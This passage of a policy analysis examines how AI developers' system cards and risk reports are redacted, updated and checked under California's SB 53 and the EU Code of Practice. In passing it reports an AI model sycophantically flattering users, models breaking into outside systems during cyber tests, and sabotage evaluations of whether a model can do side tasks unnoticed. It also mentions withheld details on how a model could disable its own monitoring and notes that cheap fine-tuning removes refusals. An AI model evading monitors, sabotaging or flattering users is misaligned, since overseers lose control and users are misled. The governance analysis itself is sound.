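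Developers have less reason to redact a system card than a risk report. Anthropic writes a risk report partly for its own chief executive, board and staff, so a full text exists before anyone prepares the public version. Developers usually write a system card for the public from the start and can leave sensitive details out of the first draft. Readers are also more likely to question a visible redaction than to notice a detail that was never included. Marked redactions are therefore likely to be less common in the documents that SB 53 covers at release than in the longer risk reports.

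### What METR found behind the marks

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were relevant to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

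METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Its complaints were minor. It said that one of the four passages redacted as "intellectual property" contained none and was only commercially sensitive, and that the reason given for redacting the fifth should have mentioned operational security. It also said that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

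The first complaint could matter in California, because SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets but not for commercial sensitivity in general. Still, the passage might have qualified as a trade secret, because the state's ordinary definition is broad. It covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

The unmarked omissions mattered more to METR than the redactions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the private answers changed METR's assessment. One led METR to drop an objection about why the model refused to help with safety research less often than its predecessors. Another helped reduce a concern about whether the training tasks rewarded power-seeking from significant to minor. METR also learned that an automated scan had failed on 4 percent of those tasks, and that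 an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, so the model had probably performed worse than Anthropic reported.

By contrast, the five redacted passages didn't greatly influence METR's conclusions. Several of the omitted facts were reassuring, so deliberate concealment is unlikely. Anthropic may not have thought them worth including. METR didn't review whether each of them belonged in the report, and a public reader wouldn't have known they existed.

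A section can also be thin without redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to assess in that section, which takes up about five of the February risk report's more than 100 pages.

### Hazardous details and stolen methods

The case for secrecy is strong for the monitoring weaknesses in the August report. Anthropic left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. A model that learned how to switch off its monitoring could use the information itself. Mowshowitz notes in his review that Anthropic had asked several models, including Mythos 5, to guess the most important weaknesses, and none named these. Publishing them would therefore have given the models information they apparently lacked.

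The report lists ten security controls and discloses that six have exceptions, but it redacts which six and what the exceptions are. Readers learn that most of the controls have exceptions, without the report showing a thief where they are. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that none of the hidden exceptions is so large that the control barely works.

Publishing the exact questions from a biology test and the model's best answers could show an attacker which obstacles the model can help to overcome. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a high score may then mean only that the model has seen the answers. The harm from disclosing training methods is commercial, because a competitor can copy a technique without paying for the failed experiments that led to it.

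None of this shows that a particular redaction was necessary. The developer is the first to decide what to redact, and it may have more than one motive, since publishing a description of a security failure can be both dangerous and embarrassing.

One of the August redactions shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Before publication, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 check the draft for omissions and excessive redactions, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the resulting review included an objection to the removal of an entire incident, which it ranked among the most informative about the model's alignment. According to the review, Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic printed the objection and called the review's criticisms fair,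 but still left the incident out.

A review by a company's own model isn't independent, as this one acknowledged, but it was right to ask whether a less specific account would protect the secret equally well. If it would, removing the whole incident isn't necessary in the ordinary sense of the word. California officials could apply the same test to a redaction under SB 53.

### Who can check a redaction

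The public can check whether a redaction has a stated reason, but not whether the reason is true or whether the developer left out other material without saying so. Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after reading the August report, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the risk reports a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

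California's retention rule preserves the unredacted text as evidence for an investigation. SB 53 doesn't require developers to file that text with the state, so an official would first need a reason to ask for it. A large developer that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in October 2025, was more direct. According to ZwillGen, it would have required developers to give state officials unredacted copies of their safety protocols on request.

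The AI Office can compare the full Model Report with the public summary or the system card, so it is better placed than any Californian agency to spot omissions as well as redactions. It can spot an omission only if the missing detail is in the Model Report. Confidentiality rules limit what it can tell the public about a secret it finds there, but it can still press the developer to publish more.

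Outside reviewers can do a similar comparison and publish their verdict, as METR did. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, can also request a review, but it hadn't done so for the August report.

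Employees may be the most useful check on omissions because they know both what happened and what the company wrote. Anthropic shares the full risk report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, its policy promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but they now receive a version with minimal redactions. ZwillGen explains that SB 53 bars developers from preventing covered employees from reporting conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law or endangers the public.

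A report can omit facts that the company itself doesn't know. Anthropic's February report rated one category of biological and chemical risk "very low". The company didn't know then that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were switched off for about 50,000 outside contractors. It discovered the problem in April and later raised the February rating to "low". Redaction rules could not have exposed the problem because nobody had withheld any information.

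Preparing documents for an outsider can reveal incidents that a company missed. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cyber tests, US Representative Greg Casar sent the company questions it hadn't fully answered, including which models and tests its search of 141,006 runs had covered and whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents (Casar, 2026). Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It explained that its original search had missed a set of transcripts, including the one for this incident, which staff came across in August while assembling material to share with METR.

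## Which model updates need new documents

A developer can change a model after release, so its system card may no longer describe the model people are using. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a "substantially modified" frontier model, and each large developer writes its own test for what qualifies. The EU Code of Practice requires updates in more situations, including some in which the model itself hasn't changed, but those updates go to the AI Office. Before SB 53 took effect, leading developers already published a card or an addendum for most releases with a new version number. They often left changes undocumented when a model kept its name, and neither law clearly requires them to tell the public about those changes.

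### California lets developers write the test

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires a large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must comply with its framework, so the more precise its test, the less discretion it has. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must also report on substantially modified models, but it doesn't have to write a framework, so it doesn't need to publish a test.

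Google has published the most explicit test for whether a later version of a model is a substantial modification. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a version qualifies if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that this gain could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

Google checks for such increases after each round of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run. It looks at the new version's size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. It compares these with the last version that had a full assessment, not the last one released, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a new assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the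 GovAI team, notes that v3.1 introduced these checks. The post welcomes the clearer process but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment.

Google's test covers only gains in capability. Suppose a new version scores the same on every benchmark but refuses far fewer requests for help with weapons. Many people would call that a substantial modification, but it would meet Google's first condition only if the company counted the drop in refusals as a new capability.

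On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. It serves as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 but contains no separate test for a "substantially modified" model. The closest rule covers updates to Model Reports, which OpenAI treats as the equivalent of California's transparency reports. OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined", for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. This rule applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. Most of OpenAI's frontier models presumably are, but the framework gives no trigger for updating the report on a model released only in the United States.

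Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 didn't give a threshold for when an updated model needs new documents. It repeated the company's proposal for a federal law requiring developers to publish system cards at deployment and keep them "updated if models are substantially modified". The proposal takes "substantially modified" from California's law and doesn't define it either. Anthropic's voluntary policy was more exact in 2025, calling for a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

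The test is part of a framework, so a developer can change it by revising the framework. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies how well developers account for such revisions.

### The EU's triggers

The Code of Practice has separate rules for the technical documentation and the Model Report. The text that AGORA reproduces requires signatories to record "relevant changes" in the information in the technical documentation, including changes in updated versions of the same model. This requirement is fairly mechanical because it depends on whether an earlier answer is still correct. If a developer doubles the maximum input length, it must correct that entry even if the change creates no new risk. Downstream providers are entitled to the latest version of the fields meant for them.

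The trigger for a Model Report requires more judgement. Under Measure 7.6 of the safety chapter, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, a provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for accepting the model's risks. They give five examples:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance as defeating its argument has occurred.
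- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example through post-training, extra tools or more computing power for each answer.
- The model's use, or the way companies build it into products, has changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

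Some of these can happen without any change to the model. If another company's model helped someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a provider with a similar model and similar safeguards might have to reassess its own. SB 53 has no such trigger for transparency reports, because a developer must publish one only when it deploys a model.

If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before it offers the changed model on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, though it may get a 15-day extension, as with a first report. The update includes a changelog with a version number, a date, and what changed and why. This would be useful to outsiders, but, as with a first report, the provider may not have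 to publish even a summary.

Providers must also update the Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report.
2. The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

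This rule may rarely matter for companies that replace their best model every few months. Anthropic and OpenAI both released successors to their September 2026 flagships in November, so the older models may no longer be among their most capable after six months. The rule matters more for a company that keeps one flagship on sale for a year and gradually adds to it.

OpenAI has adopted the six-month rule in a slightly weaker form. It promises to "determine whether to update" each report every six months, and it considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't *materially* changed. The Code's exception applies only if they haven't changed at all, so a slightly improved model would need an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's wording.

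### Changing another company's model

Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else trained. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested that such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a third is 10^26, which is California's threshold for an entire frontier model, and few companies would do that much fine-tuning.

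A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10^25 operations, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. This is one-thirtieth of the figure in the example, so a company that knew the original model's compute could do far more fine-tuning before it became a provider. Few developers now publish their training compute, so modifiers may often have to use the lower figure.

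A company whose modification of a model exceeds the compute threshold must document only that modification, not the whole model. A company that stays below the threshold doesn't count as the model's provider, however much it changes the model's behaviour. For example, training on a few thousand examples can remove a model's refusals at very low cost, without using enough compute to reach the threshold.

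California probably doesn't treat such a company as a frontier developer either. SB 53 counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

### Cards, addenda and undocumented changes

Developers were documenting updates well before SB 53, but not in a consistent form. Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but only an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 three months earlier. It explained in the addendum that Opus 4.1 wasn't "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so Anthropic's policy required no further testing, but it had run some tests anyway. OpenAI also published addenda to its GPT-5 system card for GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

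Sometimes OpenAI published no such document. In April 2025, it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Later that month, it updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI hadn't announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. The model's name stayed the same, so readers of the GPT-4o system card would have had no reason to think the card was out of date.

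In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its own safety report. Its predecessor, GPT-5-Codex, had received only an addendum five months earlier. The change looks like an effect of the law, but OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cybersecurity capability, which was a good reason to write more. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group still accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the release, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI attributed part of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework. Officials wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

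Later in 2026, the leading developers mostly published full cards for numbered updates, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the model's safety results with those of Gemini 3 Pro. These cards are consistent with both the codification view and the obligation view, because the companies were already moving towards fuller documents in late 2025.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine companies repeated and republished safety evaluations for major releases. Eight kept public release notes, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) described changes in the behaviour of existing models, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while changing the model behind it across ten releases in 19 months. It recorded the changes in its release notes, but software that used the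 name would have switched models automatically.

To find out whether SB 53 has led companies to document updates better, researchers would need a list of the changes each company made before and after January 2026, along with any document that accompanied each one. Gaps in the release notes make this list very hard to compile from outside the companies.

### One model, four changes

Suppose a large frontier developer that has signed the Code trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in California and the EU with a full system card. Over the next few months, the developer gives the model a new system prompt and new tools, adds 5 percent more reinforcement learning, and makes a smaller version by distillation. SB 53 doesn't clearly require a new report for any of these four changes.

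| Change | New SB 53 report? | Update EU documentation? | Update EU Model Report? | Past practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Only if the safety argument relied on the old prompt | Usually no new document |
| New tools | Unclear | Unclear: only if a recorded fact changes | Yes, if they materially undermine the safety argument | Mixed: sometimes an addendum |
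| 5% more reinforcement learning | Unclear: depends on the developer's test | Yes | Yes, if the change materially undermines the safety argument | Card or addendum for a new version number; otherwise often nothing |
| Smaller distilled version | Unclear | Yes, as a new model | A new report if above 10^25 operations | Usually covered in its own card or a shared one |

Nobody would call a model substantially modified if its new system prompt only asked for shorter answers. But if the old prompt told the model to refuse certain questions about pathogens, and the developer relied on that instruction when it argued that the risk was acceptable, removing the instruction would require an updated Model Report before the change went live. The removal still might not count as a substantial modification in California under a test like Google's, because the model would have gained no capability in the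 ordinary sense.

Suppose the developer now lets the model run code and control a web browser. The weights haven't changed, so the natural reading of SB 53 is that the model hasn't either. However, the statute defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", according to AGORA, which leaves some room to argue that a model with new tools is a modified version. The EU Code is clearer because it lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require an update. The developer wouldn't need an update if it had already tested the model with a browser and code execution, since its safety argument would cover them. OpenAI's appendix on dots in the GPT-6 Astra card is a good precedent for documenting a new use of a model without issuing a new card.

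Reinforcement learning can involve a lot of compute even when it is a small percentage of training. Five percent of 3 × 10^26 operations is 1.5 × 10^25, which is more than the total at which the EU presumes a model to pose systemic risk. SB 53's rule for counting compute refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The wording suggests that legislators considered reinforcement learning a material modification, but a modification can be material for counting compute without being substantial enough to need a report. Under Google's test, the need for a new document would depend on how much the model had improved and whether the improvement could affect the risk.

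The EU documentation would need an update in any case, because the form requires training compute to at least two significant figures and the total would rise from 3.0 × 10^26 to about 3.2 × 10^26. The Model Report would need an update only if the training had undermined the safety argument. Under past practice, whether the developer published anything would depend largely on marketing. If it sold the result as version 1.1, it would probably publish a card or an addendum. If it kept the old name, users might learn nothing about the change, as the GPT-4o episode shows.

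Suppose a smaller model distilled from the parent takes 2 × 10^25 operations, including those used to generate the answers it learns from. On its own, it falls well below California's threshold, so it isn't a new frontier model. But if it counts as a modified version of its parent, the parent's training may count too, which would bring the total to 3.2 × 10^26. The method might matter, because a developer that trims the parent's weights and retrains what is left is more plausibly modifying the parent than one that trains a new network on the parent's answers.

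Google counts two versions as one model if most of their underlying ability comes from "the same foundational training run". A distilled model has its own training run but gets much of its ability from its parent, so this definition leaves unclear whether the two count as one model.

Under EU rules, the developer can leave out the compute used to train the parent, but the smaller model's own 2 × 10^25 operations are enough for it to be presumed to pose systemic risk. It would need its own documentation and a Model Report, although one report could cover both models. If it had taken only 8 × 10^24 operations, it would need just the ordinary documentation unless the Commission classified it as a systemic-risk model. Companies have documented this kind of change better than the others. OpenAI covered o3 and the smaller o4-mini in one card, and Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies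 compared the safety of different versions released together.

### Matching a card to the model in use

A new card helps only if readers can tell which model it describes. In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall asked 29 questions about each of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Topics included version names, release notes, the retirement of old models, and how published safety tests relate to the model customers use. The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

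None of the nine gave outsiders a way to trace the model they were using to its published evaluation. To make this possible, the card has to name the exact version the company tested, the service has to report which version is answering, and outsiders need a way to verify that report. Most companies' cards didn't name the exact version. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can select a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

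Anthropic came closest. It uses fixed identifiers for recent models, and it states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version. But some of the card's scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Those scores are a sensible estimate of the worst case, but they don't describe the released model. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic that the identifier returned with each answer is correct.

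The problem is worse in chatbots. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version was answering users at a given time. The same model may also answer differently depending on who sells it. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI models on its Azure cloud with default content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from its files. The code changes if the files do, so a researcher who records it can later check whether the files are the same. A developer that keeps its weights secret could publish a similar code, but outsiders would need an auditor with access to the files to confirm that the code matches them.

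Researchers could also look for changes by running the same tests repeatedly, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who run such tests in good faith for research or oversight.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would have disagreed. The average of 44 percent also depends on the choice of questions and how many points each was worth. The finding that no company's model could be traced is more robust, because a single counterexample would have disproved it and the researchers searched for one. But it covers only what outsiders can verify, and a company may have complete internal records that the AI Office can ask for.

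Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- **Capability:** the developer repeats the full evaluation if benchmark scores move past a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of tests, or a new dangerous capability appears.
- **Drift:** it updates the documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount.
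- **Component:** it logs any change to parts of the system such as the prompt, filters or tools within a fixed period.

The paper's numerical thresholds are only illustrations. Its complaint that current rules apply mainly to a model's weights is fair for SB 53 but less so for the EU Code, which explicitly mentions tools and the computing power used for each answer. The paper also acknowledges that developers could train their models to look stable on the fixed tests, and suggests changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

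In the worked example, the new prompt and the new tools would each need a log entry, while the extra reinforcement learning would need at least a documentation update if it noticeably changed the model's answers. The component trigger would probably give the public the most benefit for the least work. A developer could add a dated line such as "browser access added" with almost no effort, and readers would learn from it that the system card describes an earlier setup. Changes to safety filters would need vaguer entries, since a precise description could help someone get past the filters.

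## Developers that had published no system cards

If the obligation view is right, the laws should have increased disclosure most at the companies that disclosed the least. This partly happened. xAI and Meta, whose safety documentation was late or thin in 2025, published much more in 2026. But by June 2026, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba still hadn't published tests for dangerous capabilities with their flagship models, and SB 53 may not apply to any of the three.

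### The White House commitments

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

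The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Microsoft scored 73 percent, Amazon and Meta 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Every company reported what its models could do, which the market rewards, but 11 of the 16 published nothing that earned a point on protecting model weights.

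A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and some may have kept the others without disclosing it. The scores also depend on how strictly the researchers read some vague wording. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 76 percent of the time before discussing the rest. OpenAI got no point for reporting its flagship model's limitations, although it is known for long system cards.

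The study is still useful as a record of what companies did after making commitments that the White House set up no way to monitor. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publish a report on what they had done within six months. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers weren't among the 16 signatories, so they hadn't made even these commitments.

### Which developers the laws reach

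The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent check on what companies publish. It grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank highest, and the table covers the other six.

| Developer | EU Code of Practice | Covered by SB 53? | Published tests for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Declined to sign | Unclear | Muse Spark: detailed |
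| Z.ai | No public position | Unclear | GLM-5: no details |
| Alibaba | No public position | Unclear | Qwen 3.5 Max: none |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Almost certainly | Grok 4.1 and later models: fairly short |
| DeepSeek | No public position | Unclear | V4: none |
| Mistral | Signed | Unclear | Mistral Large 3: none |

SB 53 almost certainly covers xAI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about five times California's compute threshold to train Grok 4, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the $500 million test. The other five developers don't routinely publish their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has trained a frontier model. The EU rules are easier to apply because they cover every general-purpose model on the EU market.

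Whether a company signed the Code is a poor predictor of how much it tells the public. Mistral signed and came last in the index, while Meta declined and came fourth. Mistral also promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, but according to the Future of Life Institute it hasn't done so. The mismatch is partly explained by the Code's requirement that signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office. If Mistral Large 3 poses systemic risk, Mistral could have filed a thorough report on it without the public seeing it.

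The 21 signatories have not necessarily all promised to write Model Reports. They include smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha, LINAGORA and Pleias, and the European Commission makes the safety chapter optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list.

Amazon and Microsoft both signed the Code and had less to improve, judging by their White House scores. The index doesn't cover either company, so there is less outside evidence on how their 2026 releases compare with earlier ones. Microsoft has published the EU's training-data summary for several models, including MAI-Image-2, Maynard's example, but the summaries don't cover safety tests.

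### xAI's cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that other leading laboratories had drawn criticism for publishing such documents late, while xAI appeared to have skipped the document altogether. The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

Within months, xAI published a card for Grok 4, and in August 2025 it adopted a safety policy. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the company violated the policy almost immediately by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a breach that the watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted. In November, xAI published a card for Grok 4.1. SB 53 therefore can't have directly caused xAI's first cards, although the governor had signed the law before the Grok 4.1 card appeared.

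The law's influence is clearer from 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, when xAI (2025) updated its framework and stated that it complied with the new law. However, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit in which the company argued that California's separate law on training data forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech.

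xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, follows California's list closely. Its first page has entries for "Supported languages", "Supported output modalities" and "Intended uses and restrictions", which are nearly the words of the statute. The card also gives an email address for enquiries. In eight pages, it covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and it refers to xAI's framework.

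The card includes some unflattering results. In one set of tests, the model complied with 30 percent of malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32 percent of test scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4. The card mentions that third-party evaluators tested an early version, but it doesn't name them or report their findings.

The card may also have been late. SB 53 requires developers to publish the report before or at deployment. *xAI* (2026), a page on the model marketplace OpenRouter, lists Grok 4.20's release date as 31 March, a week before the date on the card. The dates suggest a delay but don't prove a violation, because xAI could have posted an earlier version of the card.

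The next release, Grok 4.5, followed a similar pattern. xAI launched it on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted that it had no model card, and the one xAI later published is dated 14 July. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which EU law requires, is dated 8 July and gives 14 July as the day the model reached the EU market. xAI apparently had this summary ready by the US launch, but published the model card six days later, when the model reached the EU.

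xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is 22 pages long, almost three times the length of the April card, but it contains less of what SB 53 requires. Its stated primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities and "inform where this model is most useful". The tests of coding, office work, research and search come first, and the safety material doesn't begin until page 14. There is no list of supported languages, no reference to xAI's framework and no mention of outside safety evaluators. The April card's audit for sabotage is gone too. xAI may have put some of the missing items on another page, which might or might not satisfy the law.

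One test in the card measures how well Grok 4.5 can help build new versions of itself. OpenAI tracks this ability as a possible source of severe harm, but xAI presents it as a strength under the heading "R&D Enablement", with a chart comparing Grok favourably with other models on the number of tokens used. xAI also reports a score of 65.5 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, up from 54 percent for Grok 4.20. It describes the model's knowledge of this kind as "sub-threshold" without stating the threshold.

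xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August, runs to about 40 pages and again gives capabilities as its main subject. xAI now publishes a card with each major model, which it didn't do in July 2025. It is much less clear that the law has made those cards cover the required items. The index can't settle this because it graded xAI on the Grok 4.1 card, which came out before SB 53 applied. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh therefore doesn't measure the change in its later cards.

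### Meta's risk reports

Meta had already published model cards for years, with limited safety reporting. Its April 2025 card for Llama 4 had sections on safeguards and critical risks, but Meta did not publish a technical report with the model.

A year later, Meta released Muse Spark with a much fuller account of its dangers. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and gives the evidence behind the decision to launch. The section on chemical and biological risks is about 19 pages long. It concludes that the model without safeguards reached Meta's "high risk" threshold in that area, because Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone cause serious harm. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower".

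Meta tested both the released model and a version trained to be helpful without refusing. It ran the most sensitive evaluations on isolated computers without outside tools, so it treated those results as a lower limit on what the model could do. The Llama 4 card contains far less information about how Meta reached its decision.

Meta continued to publish reports for later versions. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a variant that reasons for longer and coordinates several copies of the model, and finds that the variant stays in the same risk categories. In July, Meta (2026) published a report for Muse Spark 1.1. That model again reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control.

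Meta presents the reports as part of its own updated framework. In its announcement, Meta promised to explain "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps". The announcement describes the new reports in the future tense, so the first may have come out some time after the model.

SB 53 may not have prompted Meta's report on Muse Spark, because the law may not cover the model. Assuming a peak of 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40 percent utilisation, the chip-hours that Meta reported for its two Llama 4 models come to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26. Llama 3.1's largest version was also below the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark is more capable than Maverick and may have used far more compute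 than that, but Meta could have trained a very strong model without exceeding the threshold.

EU law is more likely to cover the model's risks because its threshold is ten times lower. It also clearly required Meta to publish a training data summary for any model it put on the EU market. *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), records that Meta last updated its summary on 8 July, three months after the model's release and less than a month before EU enforcement began.

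### Customers, critics and stronger models

Press criticism is a good explanation for xAI's first cards, which followed complaints about Grok 4 and came before SB 53 applied. It doesn't explain why the April 2026 card used California's headings, since a list of supported languages would be of little interest to journalists concerned about whether Grok was dangerous.

Business customers probably also influence what xAI publishes. Microsoft's Azure catalogue page for Grok 4.20 links to xAI's card. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* also links to a model card, and Google began offering the model on 14 April, a week after xAI's card appeared. Large companies buying AI want to know what a model does well and where it might fail. The Grok 4.5 card fits that interest much better than the Grok 4.20 card does.

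Both companies also had more to report as their models improved. Once Meta found that Muse Spark might help someone make a biological weapon, it had a strong reason to explain its safeguards, whatever the law required. xAI added filters for dangerous chemical and biological questions in response to its own test results. Meta had also reorganised its AI work, and a new safety team wrote the July report, so the change of staff may account for some of the difference.

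DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral offer a rough comparison. They also sell capable models to businesses and receive plenty of press attention, yet they published no tests for dangerous capabilities, so pressure from customers and critics alone was evidently not enough to make them do so. This supports a legal explanation for xAI's reporting, since xAI is the only one of the six developers that SB 53 almost certainly covers. Meta weakens the comparison because it published the most detailed reports of the six, though it isn't clear that SB 53 required it to.

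EU law led DeepSeek to publish its training-data summary after enforcement began. This gave outsiders more information about training data, but not about safety.

### Small developers, smaller models and open weights

SB 53's civil penalty does not cover every developer that has duties under the law. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the penalty applies only to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not face this penalty, but they must still publish the seven basic items, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

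Legislators widened this gap while negotiating the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made in response to opponents, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A developer with revenue of $300 million would have counted as large under the earlier version, but under the final law it is exempt from both the penalty and the duty to summarise its risk assessments.

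Such a company could still train a frontier model. At $2 per chip-hour and the speeds assumed above, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's figure, a start-up that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't become a large frontier developer until 2028.

Employees whom SB 53 protects as whistleblowers can sue a small developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation. The attorney general might also try suing under California's general law against unlawful business practices, although SB 53 doesn't mention this. The legislators found that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

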